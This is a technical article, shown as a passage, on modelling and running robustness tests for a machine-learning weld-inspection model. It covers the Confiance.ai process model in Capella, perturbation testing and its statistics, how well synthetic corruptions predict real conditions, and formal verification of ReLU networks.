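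Roles in Capella are also more abstract than job titles. *Operational Role diagram (Operational Analysis)* (Eclipse User, 2020), a post on the tool's user forum, quotes a glossary that defines a role as a coherent set of activities that one or more people or organisations can carry out. The role diagram omits the people and organisations and shows only how the roles depend on each other. In a small company, one person might be both data engineer and ML algorithm engineer. Every activity in the model can therefore have a role even if the factory has hired nobody to fill it, so a project also needs a list of who fills each role.

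### Three levels of zoom

The complete model is too large to read as a single diagram, so Awadid and colleagues divide it into levels. An engineer can open an activity in one diagram and see the smaller activities inside it.

The top level covers the whole engineering cycle, from specification through development to integration, verification and validation. A later section explains the shape of this cycle, called the W cycle. One activity at this level is "Evaluate the trained ML Model". A system engineer can see when the evaluation takes place without reading details such as how images are blurred.

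"Evaluate robustness of the trained ML Model" is on the second level, inside that activity. It has two phases, testing with perturbed data and then formal verification, which uses mathematical proof.

The third level details the testing phase, under the name "Evaluate robustness of the trained ML Model with sampling and perturbation". Its activities are the smallest in the model and correspond directly to methods and tools that Confiance.ai's robustness researchers developed or recommended. The next section describes each activity.

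The levels have to agree. If the robustness requirement enters the testing phase on the second level but no activity on the third level uses it, either the second-level diagram is wrong or the engineers are running a test that ignores the requirement. Voirin's advice on functions, the counterparts of activities in Arcadia's other perspectives, reduces the risk of such a mismatch. In a finished model, only the lowest-level functions should have exchanges, and the functions above should just group them. When a reader hides the lower-level functions, Capella can automatically display their exchanges on the parent, so engineers need to record each exchange only once. They can also move a function to another group without rebuilding links between levels. Awadid and colleagues don't say whether they followed this advice for activities.

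They write that engineers can zoom in on any step of the cycle, but acknowledge in their conclusion that the model did not yet cover every step. They also planned a website to make the diagrams easier to navigate. *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge*, by Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues, describes the resulting site, where an engineer selects an activity and sees the programme's knowledge about it. Its example is robustness evaluation, with a Capella model and a written explanation for each step. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* announces the site's release and sorts the programme's software components into nine groups, one of them for robustness.

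The site is built on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "run the test – needs – trained model". Mattioli and colleagues use it to help engineers find information. If the graph's data were complete enough, an engineer could also use it to automate the checks described earlier, for example by searching for every item that some activity needs but no activity produces.

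### Drafts of standards and interviews with researchers

Voirin recommends that analysts start an Operational Analysis by asking users about a typical day and what makes their work harder, before modelling anything. The analysts then write down the answers as a story and turn its key words into a first model. Awadid and colleagues instead combined a top-down and a bottom-up strategy.

The modellers worked top-down, taking the overall structure from drafts of two standards, ISO/IEC 5338 on the life cycle of AI systems and the aerospace standard AS 6983. This was sensible because a company that later has to follow those standards will recognise the main steps. ISO and IEC have since published ISO/IEC 5338, and Awadid and Robert cite the 2023 edition as the basis for the programme's main engineering steps.

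Working bottom-up, they read the research teams' documents and interviewed the researchers to find methods and tools that could fill in the details of each step. They included only the methods and tools that were mature enough.

However, a researcher who has built a perturbation tool is likely to describe a process that uses one. Awadid and Robert's process includes choosing a tool from the Confiance.ai set as an activity, which fits poorly with Voirin's advice to set the solution aside at first. Renault might prefer to switch off a lamp and take new photographs, but would have to adapt the process to do so. Awadid and Robert report that systems engineers, data engineers and ML algorithm engineers from industry and academia developed the process together, so the risk of bias towards a tool is smaller than if the researchers had worked alone.

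By 2024, the programme had evaluated each method separately on a use case, but Awadid and colleagues still planned to try a succession of activities, with different tools, on the same case. Testing them together matters because a process model adds hand-overs to a set of methods. Two tools that each work well can still fail together, for example if one saves images at a size that the other can't read.

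### Other notations

BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation) is a widely used standard for drawing business processes. It uses boxes for activities, diamonds for decisions, arrows for order, and symbols for data. Lanes across the diagram usually represent roles. If engineers define a BPMN process precisely enough, software can run it and, for instance, automatically send a failed result back to the ML algorithm engineer.

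Awadid and colleagues mention BPMN as an option for modelling processes, but they also wanted to specify the workbench consistently with the processes it supports. Awadid and Robert add that they chose Capella partly because many people on their multidisciplinary team already knew it.

SPEM (Software & Systems Process Engineering Metamodel) comes from the Object Management Group, which also maintains BPMN. It is designed specifically to describe how people develop software and systems, and its main elements are tasks, work products and roles. It separates the definition of a task from its use in a process, much as the Confiance.ai meta-model separates an engineering activity from a process activity. Awadid and colleagues don't discuss SPEM, although its concepts are closer to theirs than BPMN's are. However, SPEM wouldn't have given them a way to design the workbench.

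The European project VALU3S, on the verification and validation of automated systems, created a modelling language called VVML. According to *Final Detailed Description of Improved Process Workflows* (Bauer, 2022), UML, a general modelling language for software, offers many ways to draw the same idea, and few people know all its features, so VVML restricts engineers to a small set of elements. One kind of diagram shows a method's inputs and outputs, and whether the method is manual, semi-automated or automated. Another shows the activities inside the method, with separate arrows for their order and for the items exchanged.

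The project's partners modelled 42 workflows in VVML. One of them, for the Czech company CAMEA, covers ML in traffic surveillance. It starts from a description of the system and its requirements, proceeds through nine activities and ends with a report. The activities include defining the data the test needs, generating them in a simulator, validating them and verifying the model. Bauer's lists of VVML elements include no role, so an engineer could use the diagram to find a missing input but not an activity that nobody is responsible for. The partners drew their own workflows, and Bauer notes that their level of detail varies, so a shared notation did not by itself make the processes comparable.

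| Notation | Exchanged item | Role | How it shows order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confiance.ai's adaptation of Capella | Engineering exchange | Role | Sequence link |
| BPMN | Data object | Usually a lane | Sequence flow |
| SPEM | Work product | Role | Links between uses of tasks |
| VVML | Artifact | None listed | Sequence flow |
| Ritz and colleagues' model | Artifact | Left to future work | Follows from the artifacts each activity needs |

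The formal model from Ritz and colleagues is the best suited to analysing changes because it has an explicit rule for reopening work. It has also been tried the least, and they demonstrated it on an earlier project of their own that had not reached deployment. They suggest that roles would allow rules about who does the work, such as requiring at least two developers with ten years' experience between them to select the data.

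Using Capella has several drawbacks. An organisation that wants the Confiance.ai model in its original form needs the plug-in, and someone has to maintain it as Capella changes. Newcomers have to learn Arcadia's vocabulary, in which a robustness test is an "operational process". Voirin also stresses that Arcadia is for describing and verifying architectures, not for directly executable processes, so a team that wants software to assign tasks or enforce their order has to rebuild the process in another tool.

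IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* claims that using Capella tightly integrates design, verification and validation. The institute helped develop the method, so it is assessing its own work, but the claim is plausible for a company that already designs its products in Capella, since it could link the robustness test to the design of the camera system. A factory that only wants to organise its robustness tests would probably find BPMN or SPEM simpler.

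### What the diagram leaves open

In Awadid and Robert's process, the model passes if its deviation is within the tolerance. If the deviation is "slightly greater", the engineer can reduce the intensity and test again. If it is "significantly greater", the engineer can stop and report the result. Awadid and Robert give no number for either phrase.

Suppose the tolerance at 60 lumens is 0.05 and the recall drops by 0.08. One engineer considers this slight and repeats the test in brighter light, while another considers it significant and stops. Both have followed the diagram. Arcadia does provide a place for the missing number, since Voirin explains that engineers write a condition on each sequence link that leaves a decision point. With d for the measured drop and τ for the tolerance, the conditions could be:

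- d ≤ τ: report that the model passes.
- τ < d ≤ 2τ: reduce the intensity and test again.
- d > 2τ: stop and report the failure.

A drop of 0.08 now leads to a second test, regardless of who reads the diagram. The factor of 2 is only an example. The engineers would have to justify their own figure before the test, as they do the tolerance. They should also check that the conditions cover every possible result without overlapping. The original wording fails this check because a moderate excess is neither slight nor significant.

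The engineers also need a rule for combining results across perturbations. If the model passes for dimming but fails badly for blur, the diagram for a single perturbation doesn't show whether they should go on to test sensor noise or send the model back for retraining.

The model's structure also doesn't show how good the items are. A test dataset counts as present whether it contains 5,000 well-chosen photographs or 12 copies of the same one. Engineers can partly solve this by attaching acceptance conditions to each item, such as a minimum number of defective welds at each light level. Even so, Ritz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the assumption that validating the process leads to better ML software.

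## Testing with perturbed data, step by step

One way to test whether the weld model works in dim light is to darken a set of labelled photographs by a known amount and count how many more of them it gets wrong. Awadid and Robert call this robustness testing by sampling and perturbation. In an invented example, the requirement allows the model's accuracy to fall by at most 3 percentage points when the light drops by 40%, and the factory has 2,000 photographs for the test. An UNKNOWN counts as a wrong answer here because every photograph is inside the domain of use.

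### The steps, from inputs to report

Awadid and Robert make the ML algorithm engineer responsible for the whole process. The engineer depends on colleagues for some inputs, so the table also lists other suggested participants.

| Step | Input | Output | Who else should take part | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gather the inputs | Robustness requirement, trained model, test dataset | Complete description of the test | System engineer | The requirement and the software use different units |
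| Select a tool | Description of the test, list of tools | Tool and its settings | Nobody | The tool's fixed levels skip the required intensity |
| Perturb the test set | Test dataset, tool, intensity | Perturbed dataset | Data engineer | The images look nothing like real dim photographs |
| Run and measure | Trained model, clean and perturbed datasets | Answers and scores on both datasets | Nobody | The score leaves out images that the model declined to classify |
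| Compare with nominal behaviour | Both sets of answers | Drop in performance, with its margin of error | Nobody | The engineer treats an estimate as exact |
| Decide | Drop, tolerance | Pass, repeat or stop | System engineer | The team picks its limits after seeing the result |
| Report | Everything above | Robustness report | Safety engineer, as a reader | The report omits the intensities at which the model failed |

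In the first step, the engineer records the type of problem (such as image classification), the type of data and the type of perturbation. The test also needs reliable labels, because a correct prediction can look like an error if the label is wrong. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* describes a dataset of weld photographs that records whether an expert or an operator labelled each one, so an engineer could restrict the test to the experts' labels.

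Units need particular care because many cameras don't store brightness in proportion to the light they receive. They brighten the dark tones, usually by raising the light level to the power 1/2.2. With such a camera, 40% less light multiplies each pixel value by 0.6 to the power 1/2.2, or about 0.79. An engineer who reads "40% dimming" and multiplies the pixels by 0.6 simulates a loss of about 67% of the light. The model could fail this much harder test when it would have passed the right one.

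After perturbing the photographs, the engineer should check them. The competition's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* has a separate stage for confirming that the evaluation data are reliable and representative, which Awadid and Robert's process lacks. For the weld test, an inspector could check a sample of the darkened photographs to confirm that the defects are still visible. The Renault dataset's records are also useful for these checks because they list each synthetic image's source photograph, its target levels of blur, luminosity, rotation and translation, and the order of the changes. The order matters because blur removes much of the noise already in an image but does not affect noise added afterwards.

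Unlike dimming, random noise alters a photograph differently each time, so a single noisy copy may be unusually easy or hard to classify. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, perturb each record in a table of data many times and then summarise the changes in the model's predictions. The average change over the copies describes typical behaviour, while the maximum is the worst change the test found. They also keep the altered records plausible. For example, if unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises, the perturbations should follow the same pattern, and whole-number variables should remain whole numbers.

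When measuring the model's behaviour, the engineer has to decide how to treat missing answers. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) faced this problem in *Failure or Drift?* when testing three systems that work out a camera's path from its video. Under simple image corruptions, ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in only 37 of 63 runs. DPVO and DROID-SLAM always returned a path, but under more realistic corruptions that path was often more than 100 metres off. Averaging the error over returned paths alone would have made ORB-SLAM2 look better than it was, because the average would have left out its worst runs. Thomas and colleagues therefore reported the share of usable runs first and the error second. For welds, an engineer can likewise report the share of UNKNOWN answers before the errors among the rest.

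### Three possible decisions

In Awadid and Robert's process, the engineer reports a pass if the drop in performance is within the tolerance, repeats the test at a lower perturbation intensity if the drop is slightly larger, and stops if it is significantly larger. After the first acceptable result, the engineer can keep lowering the intensity until it is close to zero.

Suppose the weld model classifies 1,940 of the 2,000 clean photographs correctly, an accuracy of 97%. The table gives invented results for four levels of dimming.

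| Dimming | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Drop in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 40 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 70 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 84 | 16 | 3.4 |

At the required 40%, the drop is 3.4 points, which exceeds the tolerance of 3. It is less than twice the tolerance, the cut-off suggested earlier, so it counts as slightly larger and the engineer tries again at 30%. The drop there is 2.8 points, which is within the tolerance, so the repetition ends.

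The model has still not met the requirement, which concerned 40% dimming. By reducing the dimming to 30%, the engineer has only measured the range of light in which the drop stays within the tolerance. A reader could easily mistake this result for a pass, so the report should give the failure at 40% first and the result at 30% as additional information.

The complete sweep is usually the better choice when software produces the images, because a few more runs on 2,000 photographs take little extra work. It also avoids the assumption that a weaker disturbance is always easier. When Thomas and colleagues added artificial rain to a video, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 metres at the mildest level to 87.9 metres at the strongest. They explain that each level changes which parts of the image remain usable, and they don't conclude that the system works better in heavy rain. An engineer who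 lowered the intensity in such a case would see the error rise.

For the same reason, stopping after a large failure often gains little. If accuracy fell by 20 points at 40% dimming, the model's developers would want to know whether the drop starts at 10% or at 35%. Stopping makes more sense if each level requires new photographs from the factory.

### Sampling error

The 2,000 photographs are a sample of the welds that the line will produce, and another 2,000 would give a slightly different drop. To estimate how different, the engineer can score each photograph 1 if dimming turns a right answer wrong, −1 if it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the drop, d. If b photographs score 1, c photographs score −1, and N is the total number, the standard error of the drop is

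SE = √( ((b + c)/N − d²) / N ).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured drop and the true one. At 30% dimming, b is 70, c is 14 and d is 0.028, so the standard error is about 0.0045, or 0.45 points. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the engineer adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured drop, which gives about 3.5 points. This is above the tolerance of 3 points, so the test hasn't proved even the weaker claim that the model copes with 30% dimming.

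The calculation relies on both runs using the same photographs. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes the same paired analysis for two models that answer the same questions, and notes that treating the two sets of answers as independent widens the confidence intervals. In the weld test, that mistake would raise the standard error from 0.45 to 0.65 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired analysis wherever practical because it gives greater precision without extra testing.

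An engineer could also choose the wrong statistical test. McNemar's test, which *TRIAGE* describes in its guidance on assessing clinical AI, uses only the cases that changed between two runs. Its basic statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. At 30% dimming the statistic is 37.3, so dimming clearly harms the model. But the requirement allows some harm, and the engineer needs to know whether the harm exceeds 3 points. A non-significant result would not show robustness either. If 2 of 12 photographs turned from right to wrong and none went the other way, the difference would not be significant, although accuracy had fallen by 17 points.

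For this purpose, medical researchers use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by less than a margin set in advance. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a protocol for comparing a dental scanner with X-rays, sets a margin of 5%. The tolerance in a robustness requirement is the same kind of margin, and the upper bound calculated above is a simple form of the test.

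More photographs would narrow the margin of error, but the engineer would need about 27,900 to bring the upper bound down to 3 points with the same rates of change. Even then, a model with a true drop of 2.8 points would pass only about half the time, because the measured drop would be above 2.8 as often as below it. An 80% chance of passing would require about 63,700 photographs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes power calculations of this kind, which engineers can do before collecting any data.

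The Renault dataset contains about 114,000 photographs. Reserving a fifth of them for testing, as in the competition protocol, would give engineers about 22,900, which is still too few. Improving the model would be much easier than collecting enough photographs. If the true drop were 1.5 points and the rates of change matched those in the table at 20% dimming, about 680 photographs would give an 80% chance of passing.

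Defective welds are a harder problem because they are rare. They make up 1.4% of the Renault photographs, so a representative sample of 2,000 contains about 28. All 28 could be among the 70 photographs that the model began to misclassify at 30% dimming. The model would then miss every defect in that light, even though its accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

This is a strong reason to use recall alongside accuracy. But 28 defects are too few to measure recall well. Even if the model found all of them, a miss rate of 10% would remain plausible at 95% confidence. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the engineer would need at least 59 defects and no misses. That would require a representative sample of about 4,200 photographs or a test set with extra defective welds.

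These figures are valid only if the photographs are independent. If the engineer makes ten noisy copies of each, the 20,000 results come from only 2,000 welds, and a weld that is hard to classify in one copy is probably hard to classify in the others. With a correlation of 0.8 between copies, the 20,000 results carry about as much information as 2,400 independent ones. To account for this, *evalci* resamples whole groups instead of individual results. Photographs from the same shift or the same batch of steel may also need to be grouped.

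### What to do after a failed or inconclusive test

Awadid and Robert compare the measured drop directly with the tolerance, so their process has no branch for an uncertain result. A stricter rule would be to pass the model if the upper bound is at or below 3 points, fail it if the lower bound is above 3, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. At 40% dimming, the bounds are 2.6 and 4.2 points, so the result is inconclusive. For a safety-critical system, the factory should then treat the model as not having met the requirement. Testing on more photographs could settle the question, but with a measured drop of 3.4 points, it would probably show that the model fails.

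The process also ends with a report and doesn't cover what happens to the failed model. The workflow in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series sends the team back to an earlier step. This is a good principle, but the engineers still have to choose which step, and for the weld model they have at least three sensible options.

The developers can retrain the model with more dim photographs. This is the natural choice if they can see what went wrong, for example if most of the new errors involve one type of seam that was always well lit in the training data. The team then has to repeat the tests for blur, rotation and everything else, because the retrained model may perform better in dim light but worse under other conditions.

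They can narrow the domain of use. If normal light is 100 lumens, 40% dimming corresponds to 60 lumens, the lower limit in the Renault case. At 20% dimming, the upper bound is 2.1 points, so the evidence supports a limit of 80 lumens. The factory would then need a light sensor, or some other reliable check, to send darker photographs to the operator. Without one, the model could still receive photographs taken below the new limit. Narrowing the domain also reduces the benefit of the model, since the operator has to inspect more welds.

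The remaining option is to return the requirement to the system engineer, who may find that it was stricter than the system needs. For example, a second lamp may make 40% dimming practically impossible, or a later inspection may catch the same defects. The system engineer could then justify a different intensity or tolerance on the basis of the system and its hazards.

### Using the same photographs again

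If the team retrains the model and tests it on the same 2,000 photographs, the second result is weaker evidence than the first. The developers may have studied the photographs that the first version got wrong and chosen new training data that resembles them. The new model could then do well on these photographs but less well on others.

Repeated testing can also let a model pass by luck, even if nobody looks at the photographs. Suppose the team tests ten versions of the model, each with a true drop of exactly 3 points. Each has about a 5% chance of passing because its upper bound happens to fall below 3. If each version had its own independent test set, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. On a shared test set, the results tend to rise and fall together, so the chance is somewhat lower but still well above 5%.

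*evalci* corrects for this by applying Holm's procedure to every comparison the user makes, not only those the user wants to report. With ten comparisons, the strongest result must be significant at the 0.5% level instead of 5%, the next at 0.56%, and so on until one fails. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the threshold a difference had to exceed roughly doubled with a method that remains valid however often people check the results as the data arrive.

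The order in which the engineer tests the intensities also matters. In Awadid and Robert's process, the engineer starts at the required level and works down until the model passes. If the true drop is too large at several levels, each one tested is another chance for the model to pass by luck. The engineer can avoid this by starting at 10% dimming, working upwards and stopping at the first level where the upper bound exceeds the tolerance. The engineer would then claim too much only if the model passed by luck at the first level where the true drop is too large, and the chance of this is at most 5%. In the weld example, the upper bounds are 0.8 points at 10% dimming, 2.1 at 20% and 3.5 at 30%, so the engineer would stop at 30% and claim robustness only up to 20%.

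It is safest to keep two test sets. The developers can use one as often as they like to compare versions. The data engineer holds back the other until the team has chosen a final model, and the ML algorithm engineer then tests that model on it once. The second set uses up scarce photographs of defects, which is probably why teams are tempted to skip it.

### The tools and their effect on the verdict

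Awadid and Robert list seven software components, six of which test robustness in the ordinary sense. The seventh tests watermarks, hidden marks that show who owns a model, against attempts to remove, dispute or evade them.

| Function | Confiance.ai component | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise and blur | Amplification Method for Robustness Evaluation | Adds noise, blur, dead pixels or missing lines to images, and noise to time series |
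| Noise and blur, with a graphical display | Chiru | Shows how performance changes under Gaussian noise and blur |
| Metamorphic tests | AIMOS | Checks whether the output changes in the expected way when the input changes |
| Corruption benchmark | Non-overlapping Corruption Benchmarker | Measures the loss of accuracy as synthetic corruptions get more severe |
| Time series | Time-series Robustness Characterizer | Adds noise, including noise linked to frequency, to sequences of measurements |
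| Adversarial attacks | Adversarial Attack Characterization | Searches for small changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer |

In a metamorphic test, the engineer specifies how two of the model's outputs should be related, for example that a slightly darkened photograph should receive the same label as the original. Because the test compares the model's outputs with each other, it can work without correct labels, as ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 notes. Engineers can therefore use it on the many photographs that no expert has labelled.

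An adversarial attack looks for a near-worst case, whereas random noise of the same size shows typical behaviour. Projected gradient descent, one of the methods available in the Confiance.ai component, calculates which small pixel changes would increase the model's error the most, applies them, trims them to the permitted size, and repeats. A model can therefore pass a noise test and fail an attack of equal intensity. The noise test is more relevant if the factory is worried about a warm sensor, and the attack is more relevant if someone could tamper with the images between the camera and the model. An attack that finds nothing doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, which is why the next section covers formal methods.

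AIMOS is the obvious choice for the dimming test because CEA-List has already used it to vary exposure in the Renault case. Awadid and Robert don't mention brightness in any of their component descriptions.

The choice of tool can change the verdict because the tools measure different quantities. At 30% dimming, 70 answers became wrong and 14 became right, so at least 84 of the 2,000 answers changed, or 4.2%, while accuracy fell by 2.8 points. If the limit were 3% for changed answers or 3 points for lost accuracy, an engineer would fail the model when measuring stability with AIMOS but, ignoring sampling error, pass it when measuring accuracy loss with the corruption benchmarker. Prakash and colleagues likewise distinguish a prediction's deviation from the original prediction, which reflects stability, from its deviation from the truth, which combines stability with the errors the model was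 already making.

Fixed severity levels can also lead to a wrong decision. *RESBev* (2026), which concerns the vision systems of cars, uses three levels of a corruption called "Dark" that multiply the image's intensity by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, reducing it by 15%, 67.5% and 70%. If the weld model passed at the first level and failed at the second, the engineer would know almost nothing about how it performs at a 40% reduction. A requirement should therefore never refer to "severity 2" without giving the underlying factor.

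*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that the same level of one corruption isn't equally hard for every model, even when the factor is stated. "Severity 3" of blur also doesn't correspond to "severity 3" of noise in any physical sense. To compare the two, a team has to relate each to its cause, such as the vibration of the line or the temperature of the sensor.

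### Artificial dimming and real dim light

A model can pass the whole test and still fail when a lamp breaks, if the photographs darkened by software differ from real dark ones in a way that affects the model's output. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied this problem with models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. They scored each model on photographs with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, and on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across the models.

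The correlation computed from the average over all the corruptions was 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Results for individual conditions varied widely.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for. It is about 75% for snow but only about 7% for brightness and night. Scores on synthetic frost also predicted scores on real fog better than scores on synthetic fog did, so a matching name is a poor reason to choose a corruption.

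The result for night is weaker evidence against a dimming test than it seems. The study draws on a widely used collection of corruptions in which the brightness corruption makes photographs lighter, and a model's tolerance of overexposed streets is unlikely to predict its performance at night. A weld line with a failing lamp is also more controlled than a city street, with its headlights and reflections.

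Agnihotri and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the overall correlation that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions when comparing models, and that researchers need not photograph those conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats this conclusion, and even counts the weak positive correlations for brightness and fog as further support for synthetic data. *DispBench* (2025) calls it a "safe assumption" that the finding also holds for optical flow, the estimation of movement between images, but does not test this.

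The conclusion is too strong for a safety decision. A factory usually has one model and a fixed tolerance, so it needs to know how large the real drop will be, which a high correlation doesn't show. Suppose three models lose 1, 2 and 3 points under synthetic dimming, and 2, 4 and 6 points under a failing lamp. The correlation is perfect, but with a tolerance of 3 points, all three models pass the synthetic test and only one passes in the factory.

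Thomas and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2025 study, later found that synthetic tests can rank models wrongly. They corrupted one recorded drive in 115 ways and compared DPVO with DROID-SLAM. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons that used simple changes to the image, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 that used corruptions based on the scene's depth and physical structure. An engineer's choice between the two systems could therefore depend on which corruption software was available.

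They then compared the synthetic results with real drives. DROID-SLAM outperformed DPVO by 18.0 metres under artificial rain combined with a change of contrast, and by 16.4 metres on a real rainy drive. It also did better both in artificial fog and on a real winter drive. On a real evening drive, however, DPVO did better by 10.9 metres, whereas DROID-SLAM had done better by 5.5 metres in the matching synthetic test, which combined brightness and contrast. DROID-SLAM had also done better at every level of an artificial low-light effect, so the mismatch with the evening drive isn't confined to corruptions that make images brighter.

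More realistic software doesn't always help, either. Changing only the brightness or only the contrast had favoured DPVO, as did the real evening drive. This agreement could easily be a coincidence, because Thomas and colleagues had one real drive for each condition, on a different route from the synthetic tests, and the ranking of the two systems had already varied by route in clean video. Their results are good evidence that the type of corruption affects which system ranks higher, but weaker evidence about which type predicts real conditions.

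There are physical reasons to expect a difference on the weld line. When one lamp fails, the light becomes uneven and the shadows around the seam change direction. A longer exposure adds blur, and the camera may also add noise by amplifying its signal. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor reproduces none of these effects.

To measure how well a model recognised photographs outside the domain of use, the weld competition's organisers gave real photographs a weight of 0.7 and synthetic ones 0.3. They used only synthetic images for the robustness score, possibly because anyone can pick out unusable photographs from an archive, but a robustness test needs carefully graded levels of blur and light.

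A factory can collect some of that graded data itself. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 distinguishes paired data, in which two samples differ only in the condition under test, from two separate datasets, one normal and one abnormal. An archive of dark photographs from past lamp failures would be a separate abnormal dataset. It is easy to obtain, but its welds differ from those in the normal photographs, so the engineer loses the advantage of pairing. To get paired photographs, someone has to photograph each weld under normal light and again with the lamps deliberately dimmed, without moving the weld.

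Even 200 such pairs would be valuable. The engineer could run the model on each weld's normal photograph, the one taken with dimmed lamps, and a copy of the normal photograph darkened by software. Suppose the model makes 9 new errors under the dimmed lamps and 8 on the software's copies. If only 2 of the welds appear in both lists, the software is exposing a different weakness from the one a lamp failure would, even though the totals are close. If 7 appear in both, the engineer has a much better reason to trust the software at intensities that nobody photographed.

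## Formal verification and the order of the two strategies

Testing the weld model on 2,000 photographs at four levels of dimming gives 8,000 results, but none for 33% dimming. An engineer would normally assume that the model behaves there much as it does at 30% and 40%. Formal verification replaces this assumption with a mathematical proof about every input in a stated set, such as one photograph at every level of dimming from 0% to 40%. According to ISO/IEC's Part 2, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

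### A proof for two units

Many neural networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Suppose a toy network has to recognise one particular defective weld. Its only input, x, is the light as a share of normal, and it has two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

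The network returns KO if the score is above 0. An engineer wants to prove that it returns KO for every x from 0.9 to 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest value of each unit. Here h₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.5, and h₂ between 0.4 and 0.5. The score can't be lower than the smallest h₁ minus twice the largest h₂, which is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3. This is above 0, so the network returns KO at every light level in the range, including those nobody tested.

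If the engineer extends the range down to 0.6, h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.5, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. The lower bound on the score is then 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the proof fails even though the network's true score is 0.5 throughout the range. The bound is too loose because it combines h₁ at x = 0.6 with h₂ at x = 1, and no photograph has both light levels.

One remedy is to split the range. The lower bound is 0.1 both from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1, which proves the property for the whole range. Branch and bound repeats this splitting wherever the bounds are too loose.

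Another remedy, called linear bound propagation, is to keep the formulas in x instead of reducing them to numbers at each step. Above x = 0.5 both units are active, so the score is (2x − 0.5) − 2(x − 0.5) = 0.5. If a unit switches on partway through the range, the method replaces it with straight lines. For example, between x = 0.4 and x = 1, h₂ never rises above the line from (0.4, 0) to (1, 0.5). Replacing h₂ with that line gives a score of at least 0.3, so the proof holds down to 40% of normal light.

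No method could extend the proof to 20%, because at that level both units output 0, so the score is 0 and the network misses the defect.

### Sound, complete and unknown

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it answers every question of the kind it accepts with either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as the failed proof for 0.6 to 1 showed. When the bounds cannot prove a property, the verifier should return "unknown", which means the model has neither passed nor failed.

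Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, survey complete methods, including one that turns each ReLU into a set of linear constraints. Let z be the unit's weighted sum, a its output, M a number larger than any value the unit can reach, and θ a variable that must be 0 or 1. In their usual form, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z + M(1 − θ), a ≤ Mθ.

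If θ is 1, they force a to equal z, and if θ is 0, they force a to be 0. An optimiser then searches for an input and a setting of every θ that together violate the property. If it proves that none exist, the property holds. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10⁹⁰, so the method is practical only if the optimiser can rule out most of them without trying each one.

A sound approximate proof is as valid as an exact one. As Khedher and colleagues point out, if the approximated set of outputs is safe, the real set is safe too. Approximate methods do, however, return more unknown results. Khedher and colleagues suggest exact methods for safety-critical applications that need precise results and approximate ones where speed matters more, which could mislead an engineer about whether approximate proofs are valid.

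A verification report should include the cases that the verifier could not decide. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an image classifier that gets 83.5% of 10,000 test photographs right. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% of the photographs that the answer stays right if every pixel changes by up to 2 levels out of 255. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The true share of robust photographs therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. The model meets a requirement of 65% and fails one of 75%, but whether it meets a requirement of 70% is unknown. For a safety-critical system, engineers should count the undecided photographs as not robust, which gives a figure of 66.0%.

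### What a proof needs as input

Awadid and colleagues mention that formal verification needs formally written properties and access to the model's internal structure. An engineer who adds the verification phase to a process model should include both as exchange items, along with three others.

| Input | Who could supply it | Example for the weld model | Consequence if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
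| Formal property | System engineer and ML algorithm engineer | This weld stays KO at every light level from 60% to 100% | The verifier has nothing to prove |
| Model internals | ML algorithm engineer, or the model's supplier | A file with every layer and parameter | The team can only test the model from outside |
| Supported architecture | ML algorithm engineer | Only layers that the chosen verifier can process | The verifier rejects the model, or the team has to change it |
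| Manageable size and dimension | ML algorithm engineer | A small network and few varying inputs | Most results are "unknown" |
| Agreement to accept the proof | Safety engineer, from the assessor or authority | A written list of accepted tools and properties | The proof may not count towards approval |

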